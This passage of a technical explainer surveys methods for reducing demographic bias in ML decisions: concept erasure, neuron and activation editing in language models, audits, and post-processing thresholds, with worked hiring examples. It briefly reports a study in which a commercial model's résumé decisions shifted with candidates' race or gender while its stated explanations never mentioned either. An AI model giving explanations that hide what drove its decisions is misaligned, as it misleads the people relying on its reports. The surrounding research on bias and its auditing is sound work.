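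The guarantee also covers only the people whose representations the engineer used to calculate the transformation. Their group means are estimates, so small differences between the groups remain among new applicants. These differences grow with the number of coordinates in the representation and shrink as the sample gets larger.

### What full independence would add

A stronger goal is statistical independence, which requires the whole distribution of the erased representation to be the same in every group. Any decision based only on this representation then satisfies demographic parity, whatever the cut-off and however complicated the later layers.

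Independence does not guarantee equalized odds. Suppose the employer in the hiring example, where 60% of A's applicants and 40% of B's are qualified, accepts half of each group's 1,000 applicants. Even with the best possible choices, the employer accepts 500 of A's qualified applicants and rejects the other 100, and accepts all 400 of B's qualified applicants along with 100 unqualified ones. The true positive rates are 83% for A and 100% for B, and the false positive rates are 0% and 17%. These choices include 200 wrong decisions, and no other selection rate shared by both groups gives fewer.

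Equal rates therefore disadvantage the group with more qualified members, at least if the labels are correct. If the labels are biased against group B, the actual disadvantage may be smaller.

### Erasing across everyone or among equals

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare people with the same true label, while INLP's basic version and LEACE equalise group means over the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these aims conflict. In the paper's terms, linear guardedness is *global* if group means are equal over the whole population, and *task-conditional* if they are equal among people with the same task label, here among the qualified and, separately, among the unqualified.

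The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a linear score averages g₁ for qualified applicants and g₀ for unqualified ones, and that these averages are the same in both groups, as task-conditional guardedness requires. In the hiring example, the overall averages are

group A: g₀ + 0.6(g₁ - g₀)

group B: g₀ + 0.4(g₁ - g₀).

They differ by 0.2(g₁ - g₀). Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, which means the qualified and the unqualified have the same average score. The same argument works whenever the task and the attribute are associated, so a representation that keeps a linear signal about the task can be guarded globally or task-conditionally, but not both.

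If a globally guarded score still separates qualified from unqualified applicants by one point within each group, it must put B's members 0.2 points above equally qualified members of A. Requiring full independence doesn't avoid this conflict, as He and colleagues prove with a similar argument. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), doesn't avoid it either. It adds the condition that the covariance between the representation and the task label must not change, which preserves the task signal, so some difference between equally qualified people has to remain.

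An experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows that erasing a protected attribute can reduce accuracy more when the attribute is more strongly associated with the task label. They took the tweet-sentiment task from Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial experiment and varied how strongly sentiment was associated with the writer's race. With no association, INLP reduced accuracy from 76% to 75%. When Black writers wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, it reduced accuracy from 84% to 67%. The classifier probably reached 84% partly by using race as a shortcut, but 67% is also well below the 76% it achieved when race and sentiment were not associated. They had also noticed that gender can be impossible to predict from the representations across a whole dataset but still predictable among nurses. In their fairness experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier only on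 people who shared one randomly chosen task label.

He and his colleagues pursue the task-conditional aim with a method called TC-LEACE. It keeps LEACE's formula, but P now picks out the direction in which the groups' means differ among the qualified and the direction in which they differ among the unqualified. Calculating the transformation requires the task label and the attribute for everyone in the sample, but the same fixed transformation can then be applied to everybody without any labels. Every linear score then has the same average for qualified members of both groups, and likewise for unqualified members. This achieves equalized odds for average scores only, and it fails in the same way on a distribution like the one at -2, 0 and +2.

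#### Chest tubes and faces

He and colleagues designed TC-LEACE for privacy. A hospital might want to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing whether a patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. They used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

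| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The last row shows *conditional leakage*, the information about the attribute that the representation adds once the task label is known. LEACE and TC-LEACE left about the same amount, but TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused in the linear model. Much of that loss was on patients with tubes. Before erasure, the linear model was better at distinguishing treated collapsed lungs from healthy images than at distinguishing untreated ones, probably in part because it used the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, it was much worse at detecting treated cases, with an AUC 0.194 lower. As with group A in the hiring example,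 erasure penalized the group in which the condition is more common.

LEACE would also have passed two common audits. A linear predictor of chest tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to calculate the transformation, as the theorem guarantees. A stronger attacker given only the erased representations scored 0.804 on new images, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. An auditor relying on these results could miss that the representations still contain information about chest tubes beyond the diagnosis, as the leakage among patients with the same diagnosis shows.

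Another method, orthogonalisation, did worse. It uses a regression to predict each representation from the attribute and subtracts the prediction. When tested against a small neural network, it raised conditional leakage by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original representations.

The chest-tube evidence comes from one pair of labels, and each test split had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. He and colleagues therefore also tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photos. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place, mostly in nonlinear form.

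TC-LEACE's advantage was much smaller here. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, LEACE reduced the AUC for comparisons between people who differ in the attribute, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss, a gain of 0.020 to 0.022. In the third with the weakest association, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE. The planned test of its advantage over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the hiring example, the shares of qualified people differ by 0.2, close to the average of 0.226 in the strongest third, so an employer might expect a similarly small gain. The employer would still have to check selection rates and gaps in true positive rates, which the study did not measure.

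Engineers can also try to separate the attribute from the task before erasing anything. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) first transform the representation so that erasing the attribute does less damage to the task information, then apply an existing erasure method. In their tests, this raised accuracy in the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, while about as much information about the attribute remained.

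### Removing nonlinear traces

Stopping nonlinear predictors as well means making the representation independent of the group, and this limits what can survive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states the limit in terms of information. If R is the erased representation, X the original and G the group, then perfect erasure implies

I(R; X) ≤ H(X | G).

The left side is the information R keeps about X, and the right side is the information remaining in X once the group is known.

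Suppose a network has four equally common representations, x₁ and x₂ for one group and x₃ and x₄ for the other. Identifying one of the four takes two bits, one of which gives the group. An eraser that sends x₁ and x₃ to one new value, and x₂ and x₄ to another, hides the group completely and keeps the other bit, which is the most the limit allows.

The limit counts all information, whether or not it is useful for the task. If x₁ and x₃ are the qualified applicants, this eraser preserves qualification perfectly. But if x₁ and x₄ are qualified, each new value contains one qualified and one unqualified type, so the surviving bit is useless to the employer. Without task labels, the calculation does not favour the useful pairing.

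The proposed erasers reach the limit when the groups' distributions match apart from relabelling, as they do here. If one group splits 50/50 between its two representations and the other 90/10, the eraser has to assign some people at random, which loses further information. The theory also assumes that the number of possible representations is finite and that the groups share none of them, so the original representation always reveals the group. Real representations are continuous, and engineers have to estimate their distributions from samples.

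#### Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder

Obliviator, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), trains a small encoder network to produce new representations. It uses HSIC, a measure of dependence based on whether people with similar representations also tend to share a group. With suitable settings and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if representation and group are independent, so it would detect the pattern at -2, 0 and +2 that LEACE misses. Obliviator lowers the HSIC between the new representation and the group while keeping it high between the new representation and the original. A supervised version also preserves the new representation's dependence on the task labels.

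The encoder may fail to carry over useful features if it is trained too little, but training it too much before erasure begins can make its representations so complex that the method has difficulty removing the attribute.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, object to using HSIC to preserve information. Multiplying a representation by a constant leaves its information unchanged but can change its HSIC. They use HSIC only for erasure and preserve the rest with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. An encoder e turns x into a new representation, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from that representation and the person's group g. Training lowers

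average squared error of d(e(x), g) + λ × HSIC(e(x), g).

The decoder receives the group separately, so the encoder only has to pass on the other information the decoder needs. After training, the engineer keeps only the encoder, which does not need the group as an input.

Simai and colleagues prove that a new representation fully independent of the group keeps as much information as any such representation can, if reconstruction is perfect. The proof assumes that a fixed function generates each x from the group and a hidden factor u, that different combinations of the two never produce the same x, and that u is independent of the group. The last assumption fails in the hiring example because qualification, which is part of what the encoder should preserve, is more common in A than in B.

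One simulation tied one of three hidden numbers to the attribute with increasing strength. A neural network trained to recover the attribute from the encoder's output stayed at chance throughout. The encoder kept the two unrelated numbers almost intact but gradually lost the third as its tie to the attribute grew. In hiring, this would mean losing the information about qualification that overlaps with group membership.

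On Bias in Bios with BERT, new classifiers predicted gender correctly from the autoencoder's representations about 56% of the time, while always guessing "male" would score 53.7%. They predicted profession with about 74% accuracy, compared with 61% using representations from the supervised version of Obliviator and 56% using those from the unsupervised version, at a similar level of erasure. With representations from LLaMA, a more recent language model, profession accuracy was about 81%, but classifiers still predicted gender correctly about 63% of the time.

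These results don't show that training reached the conditions of the theorem. Training relies on estimates from batches of data and isn't guaranteed to find the best encoder. A classifier that scores near chance may also have missed information that another would find. For every method, Simai and colleagues trained with five random seeds and reported the run with the best balance of accuracy and erasure, so a typical run may do worse. They acknowledge that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

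*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering the protected attribute without damaging the representation, unless the method's designer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in an encrypted form that no feasible test could detect.

### What an operator needs

Erasure requires access to the network's activations and a sample of people with recorded group membership, but not the original training data. An employer that rents its screening software usually cannot use erasure or retraining. LEACE needs no training and ran about 100 times faster than an earlier adversarial method for linear erasure. On BERT's Bias in Bios representations, the autoencoder took about nine minutes and 15 rounds of unsupervised Obliviator took about 25 minutes, both on one high-end processor.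 Engineers can also insert transformations like LEACE's at many layers of a language model, which is a form of activation editing.

The operator must also decide whether to refit the last layer. The old weights were fitted to the original representations, so keeping them may reduce accuracy somewhat. If refitted, the layer can learn to use whatever information about the group remains, and on Bias in Bios refitting brought back most of the gap that LEACE had closed. It makes sense to measure the chosen fairness criterion on the final decisions with and without refitting, using people whose data wasn't used for the erasure.

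## Editing the weights and activations of a trained network

An operator can also change a trained network's weights directly, without going back to the training data, or change its activations at every layer while it runs. Changing the weights requires a labelled sample of a few hundred or a few thousand people, while changing the activations requires only texts that differ in the group they mention.

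### Searching for less biased weights

Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, start from a trained network and a validation set, which is a labelled sample kept out of training. They give every candidate set of weights a score:

score = balanced accuracy if the bias is below 0.05, and 0 otherwise.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of qualified applicants accepted and the share of unqualified applicants rejected. In the hiring example it is (0.72 + 0.86)/2 = 0.79, but the gap in true positive rates is 0.20, so the network scores 0. Closing the gap by accepting more applicants from group B, as in the penalty example, would score 0.80, and closing it by rejecting more from group A would score 0.73. The search ranks the first repair higher, but it will return the second, which is levelling down, if it finds nothing better.

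Savani and colleagues search for new weights in three ways. *Random perturbation* multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1 (the standard deviation is 0.1) and picks the best decision threshold for the result. It repeats this many times and keeps the version with the highest score. *Layerwise optimisation* changes one layer at a time and uses the results so far to predict which weights to try next. *Adversarial fine-tuning* trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the bias of the main network's decisions on a small batch of people. The adversaries used in retraining usually guess a person's group instead. The critic's estimate changes smoothly with the main network's weights, so ordinary training can lower it. Training multiplies the main network's usual loss by a factor that stays at 1 while the estimated bias is safely under the limit and grows once it isn't.

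Even random perturbation did well on many small tables of personal data. A harder task was judging from celebrity photos whether someone looks young, with skin tone as the protected attribute. On this task, random perturbation lowered balanced accuracy from about 0.82 to 0.79, while adversarial fine-tuning raised it to about 0.91. Some of that gain may come from extra training, since only the last layers of the original network had been trained on these photos.

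A small validation set makes such a search unreliable. Savani and colleagues found it hard to keep the bias under the limit on new people when a dataset had few rows. With 50 applicants per group in the hiring example, the measured gap has a standard error of about 13 points, so a search through hundreds of candidate networks can easily find one whose measured gap is under 5 points by chance. The operator needs to check the chosen network on a fresh sample.

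They also trained the same network from ten random starting points. On records from a bank's marketing campaign, the standard deviation across these runs was only 0.2 percentage points for accuracy, but 5.1 points for the gap in true positive rates between age groups. Two equally accurate networks trained on the same data can therefore differ a lot in bias. The weights that contributed most to the bias also changed with the starting point, so an edit that repairs one network can't simply be copied to another.

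Malik (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, trains an agent to find edits by trial and error. The agent sees the weights of the network's last layer, scales or shifts each of them, and receives a reward that combines accuracy on ordinary data with accuracy on a test designed to expose the bias. Malik tried this on a deliberately biased classifier of toxic comments, which had learned to associate words such as "black" with toxicity. Learned shifts raised accuracy on the bias test from 54.5% to 62.2% and lowered accuracy on ordinary comments from 79.7% to 74.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased data reached 60.6% and 73.7%, but the differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between runs. The agent's main advantage is that the reward can be anything the operator can measure, including a gap in error rates that training can't lower directly. Editing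 all the layers of a large network this way is still infeasible.

### Switching off neurons

None of these searches involves working out what a weight does. Another approach is to find the neurons responsible for a bias and either set their activations to zero or remove them permanently (pruning). This works well only if those neurons do little else.

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, show that gender neurons often have many other functions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, sentences to complete. Some had a subject whose gender is a fact, such as a sister, and others had a subject with only a stereotyped gender, such as a nurse. They then switched off the 50 neurons that they estimated contributed most to the stereotyped answers. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the probability of the correct answer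 to the factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. Llama had favored the correct gender in every factual prompt before the edit, but afterwards it favored something else in about one in ten.

In the stereotype prompts, the edit also lowered the probability of the opposite gender, from 28.9% to 23.8%, while neutral words such as "person" became more likely. Veloso and Schütze also traced which internal connections Llama used for each type of prompt. The connections it used to guess gender from a stereotype were enough to fully reproduce its performance at inferring gender from a pronoun. A test containing only stereotypes would have missed the damage. A model used only to screen job applicants may not need to associate "sister" with female, but one that also writes letters or translates does.

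Other neurons that seem just as closely tied to bias have almost no effect when switched off. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for neurons in GPT-2 Small that responded more strongly to stereotyped sentences than to others. Some responded more than 700,000 times as strongly, although a ratio can be that large just because its denominator is close to zero. D'Souza switched off the top 100 in each of three parts of the model, one at a time. The likelihood of stereotyped completions fell by 0.01% to 0.03% on average and by 0.71% at most, and nearly half of the edits raised it.

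Switching off many neurons together didn't reduce the bias much. A classifier reading GPT-2's activations could distinguish stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences 73% of the time, and removing about 5% of the neurons reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza switched off the most important neurons in GPT-2, the model still preferred the stereotyped sentence in 55.85% of cases, down from 55.97%. No preference would be 50%.

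D'Souza's explanation is that each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to a running total instead of replacing the total. Suppose the total is (1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3) and the strength of the stereotype is the average of the first two numbers, which is 1.0. If the important neurons contributed (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), switching them off leaves (0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3), which lowers the strength to 0.5. The remaining strength comes from other neurons and the initial encoding of the words, which already contains much of the signal.

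The two studies used different models and tasks, and they chose neurons by different rules. Veloso and Schütze picked neurons that contributed to the model's answer. D'Souza picked neurons that responded differently to stereotypes or helped a separate classifier, and a neuron can do either without having much influence on the answer. An operator would do better to choose neurons by their effect on decisions, then test what else the edit breaks.

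Neuron edits can also target biases unrelated to groups of people. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to get higher scores. Many reward models give higher scores to answers that are long or contain bold text or exclamation marks, regardless of content. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with five such features and fix each neuron at its median value. These neurons make up under 2% of the total. Each then has the same activation for every answer, so answer length can no longer affect the score through these neurons.

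Length can still affect the score through the other neurons, and in one of the two reward models it evidently did. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, the neuron edit raised that model's accuracy from 77.9% to only 78.0%. Subtracting a small penalty for every character raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better answer was longer, a drop the neuron edit avoided.

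### Moving activations to a midpoint

If many neurons share a signal, it may be easier to edit a direction that runs across all of them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, do this with affine concept editing, a form of activation editing. For race, the steps at each layer are:

1. Run the model on texts that signal White people and on texts that signal Black people. Average the activations over each set, which gives two vectors, r₊ and r₋.
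2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that coordinates which vary a lot count for less. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it u.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the two groups along this direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. Whenever the model runs, replace each activation vector v with v - (v·u - b)u.

The last step moves v along u to the midpoint. Karvonen and Marks calculated a second direction, for gender, and applied both shifts to every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. They took the directions from short synthetic texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, not from the résumés they tested on.

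For example, a layer might have two numbers, with r₊ = (4, 3), r₋ = (1, 1) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The difference between r₊ and r₋ is (3, 2). Dividing it by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and rescaling that to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The groups' averages lie at 4.8 and 1.4 along u, so the midpoint is 3.1. An activation of (5, 2) lies at 4.6, which is 1.5 above the midpoint. Subtracting 1.5u moves it to (4.1, 0.8), which lies at the midpoint. Removing the whole component along u instead would give (2.24, -1.68), a much larger change. When Karvonen and Marks removed the whole component in two of Google's Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

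Unlike LEACE, the affine edit does not guarantee linear guardedness, so the case for it rests on experiments. In this example, it moves the two group averages to (2.98, 1.64) and (2.02, 2.36). They still differ because dividing by the standard deviations tilts u away from the line that joins the averages. LEACE avoids this problem by converting its correction back to the original units, a step the affine edit lacks.

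### Anti-bias prompts and company descriptions

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real information technology résumés, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The instructions seemed to work in this simple setting, where the racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was at most about 2 percentage points in each of four open models.

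They then added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. In some tests they also added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, the earlier instructions left gaps of up to 12 points. Every clear gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. With Meta's description in the prompt, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Deleting the passages on diversity from that description didn't remove these gaps.

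Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding mostly closed the gap, but adding the top-10% instruction reopened it. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, yet none of the model's explanations mentioned either. Operators therefore can't assume that a prompt that works in one setting will work in another, or rely on the model's stated reasons to show when the prompt has failed.

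The affine edit remained much more effective. Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gap was below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The table gives average interview rates with Meta's description in the prompt, and the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU, points |
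| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | -0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | -0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | -1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | -3.71 |

The gap closed in different ways across models. In Mistral Small, the rate for Black candidates fell to the rate for White ones, which is levelling down. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose, and the model accepted about 13 points more candidates overall. The procedure fixes a midpoint between activations, not between interview rates, so it doesn't control which of these happens. Nobody had recorded which candidates were qualified, so the study can't show whether the new decisions were better. It measures audit bias, and an employer who cares about equal opportunity would have to measure true positive rates separately.

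Averaging over the four instructions also hides some gaps. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, which partly cancel out in the average. An employer uses one prompt, so the relevant gap is the one under that prompt.

The most encouraging result is that the edit reduced bias even when only a college hinted at the candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Mistral Small favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points on average. After the edit, it favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 point, even though the race direction came from texts that contained no such clue. A college also signals other things, such as prestige,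 but the race edit wouldn't be expected to remove a preference based on those.

The tests covered only Black and White men and women applying for jobs in one line of work. It is unknown whether the edit works as well for biases based on age or disability, or against other ethnic groups. The edit also requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in the commercial models but could not apply the edit to them.

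### When an edit only makes a model answer less

An edit can improve a bias score without changing the preference behind it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found this with BBQ, a widely used test that asks questions about people from different groups. The model can name one of them or answer "unknown". When the text doesn't settle the question, "unknown" is correct, and the score is

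share of questions where it names someone × (2p - 1),

where p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that names someone 90% of the time and follows the stereotype in 70% of those answers scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If an edit makes it name someone only 30% of the time, the score drops to 0.12, although its answers are as stereotyped as before.

Li and colleagues calculated a direction from the average difference between activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then subtracted a multiple of each activation's component along it. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the score in all 11 categories of the test, by 0.143 on average. They also scored questions that the text does settle, counting only answers that named someone. That score fell in eight categories and rose for age and religion, with an average drop of 0.020 across all 11. In a check of 1,500 of these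 questions, 20.8% of the answers wrongly changed to "unknown". Accuracy on the religion questions fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

This was a severe test, because the edit subtracted eight times the component, when subtracting it once would have removed it. The drop in answering explained more than half of the change in only 17% of 99 combinations of settings. In Llama-3.2-3B it explained almost none of the change, and the stereotyped preference itself weakened in all six categories tested. Li and colleagues also built a direction from gradients, which show how to change the activations to raise the non-stereotyped answer relative to the stereotyped one. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction weakened the stereotyped preference more than the original direction did, and changed the rate of "unknown" answers by a fourteenth as much. In Llama-3.2-3B, it did worse than the original.

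Karvonen and Marks allowed only yes or no answers, so their models couldn't avoid a decision by answering "unknown". But a screener that rejects everyone also has no gap between groups' acceptance rates, so a report on an edited model should give each group's rate as well as the gap.

### Equal decisions with a race signal inside

Even when a model's decisions are equal across groups, its activations may still contain a signal that could make them unequal. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied this in mortgage lending by giving 1,500 pairs of invented applications to Gemma-3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, so on this evidence it has no known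 bias.

Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer, until the last layer almost erased it. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations. They pushed the activations of 32 approved applications with White names towards those of Black names. In some of the middle layers, a push of 40 times the average difference turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Pushing approved applications with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect, and neither direction turned many rejections into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, applications with Black names were the sensitive ones instead.

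A push of that size is far larger than the effect of any name on its own. At its ordinary size the signal left approvals equal, so the experiment shows that the model can respond to it, not that it normally does. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that differences between names of the same race were smaller and flipped far fewer decisions. This makes it unlikely that just any change of name would have the same effect, but the smaller size of those differences, and not only their direction, may explain part of the result. They searched for individual features that encoded race and found none, which fits D'Souza's view that such signals are spread across many neurons.

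Equal decisions in one test are still weak evidence of equal decisions in the next. Tripathy and Buckmann report that deliberate changes to the prompt or a little further training could make the mortgage decisions unequal. Karvonen and Marks had tested the same model, Gemma-3 12B, and found that a company description alone produced a racial gap of about 10 points in favour of Black candidates. In the mortgage study, by contrast, pushing the model's internal representation of applicants with White names towards Black counted against them. So the sign of an internal signal's effect can depend on the task, and an operator can't infer it from another study of the same model.

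Tripathy and Buckmann propose that auditors test both decisions and activations, adding the difference between groups to the activations at sensitive layers to see whether decisions change. An affine edit resets every activation along u, so it would cancel a push along u at the next layer, and the model would pass the test whatever else its activations contained. A better test would recalculate the difference between groups from the edited model's activations. In the two-number example, that remaining difference is (0.96, -0.72), at right angles to u, so the edit would not cancel a push along it. The auditor should also try random pushes of the same size, because a large enough push in almost any direction may disrupt a model.

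A model can fail this test without having a biased decision process, so a failure only indicates where to look, and the operator still has to audit actual decisions to determine whether there is a bias. Removing every trace of race could also damage abilities the operator needs. The audit should use the employer's real prompt, job description and selection rate, and the employer should repeat it whenever any of these changes.

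## Group-specific thresholds and randomised corrections

Even an employer that only rents its screening software can decide how to act on the model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds, also explain how to enforce it without changing the model. They add a rule whose only inputs are the model's output and the applicant's group. The employer needs past outputs, groups and true outcomes to set the rule, but not the applications themselves. It must also know each new applicant's group to apply the rule, which raises legal problems.

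### A pair of error rates that both groups can reach

The hiring model outputs only yes or no, so the rule consists of four probabilities. For each group, the rule sets the chance of accepting someone the model accepted and the chance of accepting someone it rejected.

Each choice of probabilities puts a group at a point (false positive rate, true positive rate). Following the model puts group A at (0.20, 0.80). Rejecting everyone puts it at (0, 0), accepting everyone at (1, 1), and reversing every decision at (0.80, 0.20). The employer can reach any point in the four-sided shape with those corners by mixing these policies at random, but no point outside it. For example, keeping a random half of the acceptances gives (0.10, 0.40). The corners for group B are (0, 0), (0.10, 0.60), (1, 1) and (0.90, 0.40).

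Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the two shapes overlap. Neither group's current point is in the overlap, because B can reach a true positive rate of only 0.64 at a false positive rate of 0.20, and A can reach only 0.40 at a false positive rate of 0.10.

Finding the best point in the overlap is a linear programme: the quantity to minimise and all the limits are weighted sums of the four probabilities. The example has 1,000 qualified and 1,000 unqualified applicants in total, so the number of wrong decisions at a shared point is

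1,000 × (FPR + 1 - TPR).

A linear programme with a solution of this kind always has one at a corner. Here the best corner is where the upper edges of the two shapes cross:

group A: TPR = 4 × FPR

group B: TPR = 0.60 + (0.40/0.90) × (FPR - 0.10).

The solution is a false positive rate of 0.15625 and a true positive rate of 0.625. To reach these rates, the employer keeps each of A's acceptances with probability 0.625/0.80 = 0.78125 and leaves A's rejections unchanged. It keeps all of B's acceptances and turns a random 6.25% of B's rejections into acceptances. The table gives averages over these random changes.

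| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified and accepted | 480 | 375 | 240 | 250 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 80 | 62.5 | 60 | 93.75 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.156 | 0.10 | 0.156 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 43.8% | 30% | 34.4% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 85.7% | 80% | 72.7% |

Equalized odds now holds, but accuracy has fallen from 79% to 73.4%, and the decisions are further from satisfying predictive parity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) starts from a similar correction and argues that changing the stakes of the decision can change how people behave and so overcome the conflict between the two criteria.

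### Who bears the cost

With the correction, 105 qualified applicants from group A lose their acceptances and 10 more from group B are accepted. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to this kind of levelling down when the losses to the better-treated group do nothing for the other group and only make two numbers match.

The most accurate way to reach equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, from the model's yes/no answers is pure levelling down, which keeps a random 75% of A's acceptances and changes nothing for B. Accuracy is then 74%. Raising B's true positive rate to 0.80 instead would mean accepting a random half of B's rejected applicants, 80 of them qualified and 270 unqualified, and accuracy would fall to 69.5%.

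Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why this happens so often. The criterion doesn't fix the level at which the rates must match, so the level is set wherever accuracy is highest. Changing the model's lowest-confidence decisions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of these. Changing a few in each group therefore loses less accuracy than bringing the worse-treated group all the way up, which would mean overturning higher-confidence decisions.

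Levelling down can also happen when the model itself is changed. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the reductions method on the Adult census data, using deeper decision trees in the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit. They enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the method raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's.

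How bad levelling down is depends on what the decision distributes. In cancer screening, lowering the detection rate for one group means missing cancers without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, for example to remove an entrenched advantage in the competition for something scarce. Job interviews are often scarce, so an employer might defend moving places from A to B. But under the equalized-odds correction, A loses an average of 122.5 places and B gains only 43.75, so most of the places A loses go to nobody, and total acceptances fall from 860 to about 781.

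### Deciding by lot

If the model gives only yes/no answers, the employer needs a lottery. Without one, it can only follow the model, reverse it, accept everyone or reject everyone in each group. It could then put A and B at the same point only by accepting all 2,000 applicants or rejecting them all.

Xian and Zhao (2024) acknowledge in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that under a randomised rule two people with identical features may get different decisions, which can seem unfair to them. The hiring lottery also ignores merit, because the strongest applicant the model accepted from A has the same 22% chance of losing the place as the weakest.

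Individual fairness requires that similar applicants have similar chances. Lotteries can meet this requirement, but this one does not. If the model accepts two equally good applicants, one from each group, the applicant from B is certain to keep the place and the applicant from A has only a 78% chance. The employer would also have to draw only once for each applicant and record the result, because otherwise rejected applicants could reapply until they won.

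Xian and Zhao suggest tolerating a small gap between groups in exchange for decisions that aren't randomised. This doesn't help an employer who has only the model's yes/no answers, because the only useful non-random rule is to follow the model, which leaves the 20-point gap. It becomes an option once the employer has the model's scores.

### Scores, better data and minimum rates

A score shows which of B's rejected applicants came close to being accepted. In a favourable case, the 140 with the highest scores might include 80 who are qualified. Lowering B's threshold just enough to accept these 140 would then give B the same error rates as A, so equalized odds would hold without a lottery or any loss to A, and accuracy would rise to 80%. If the score ranked B's rejected applicants no better than chance, the top 140 would include only about 32 qualified people, and a lower threshold would do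 no better than the lottery.

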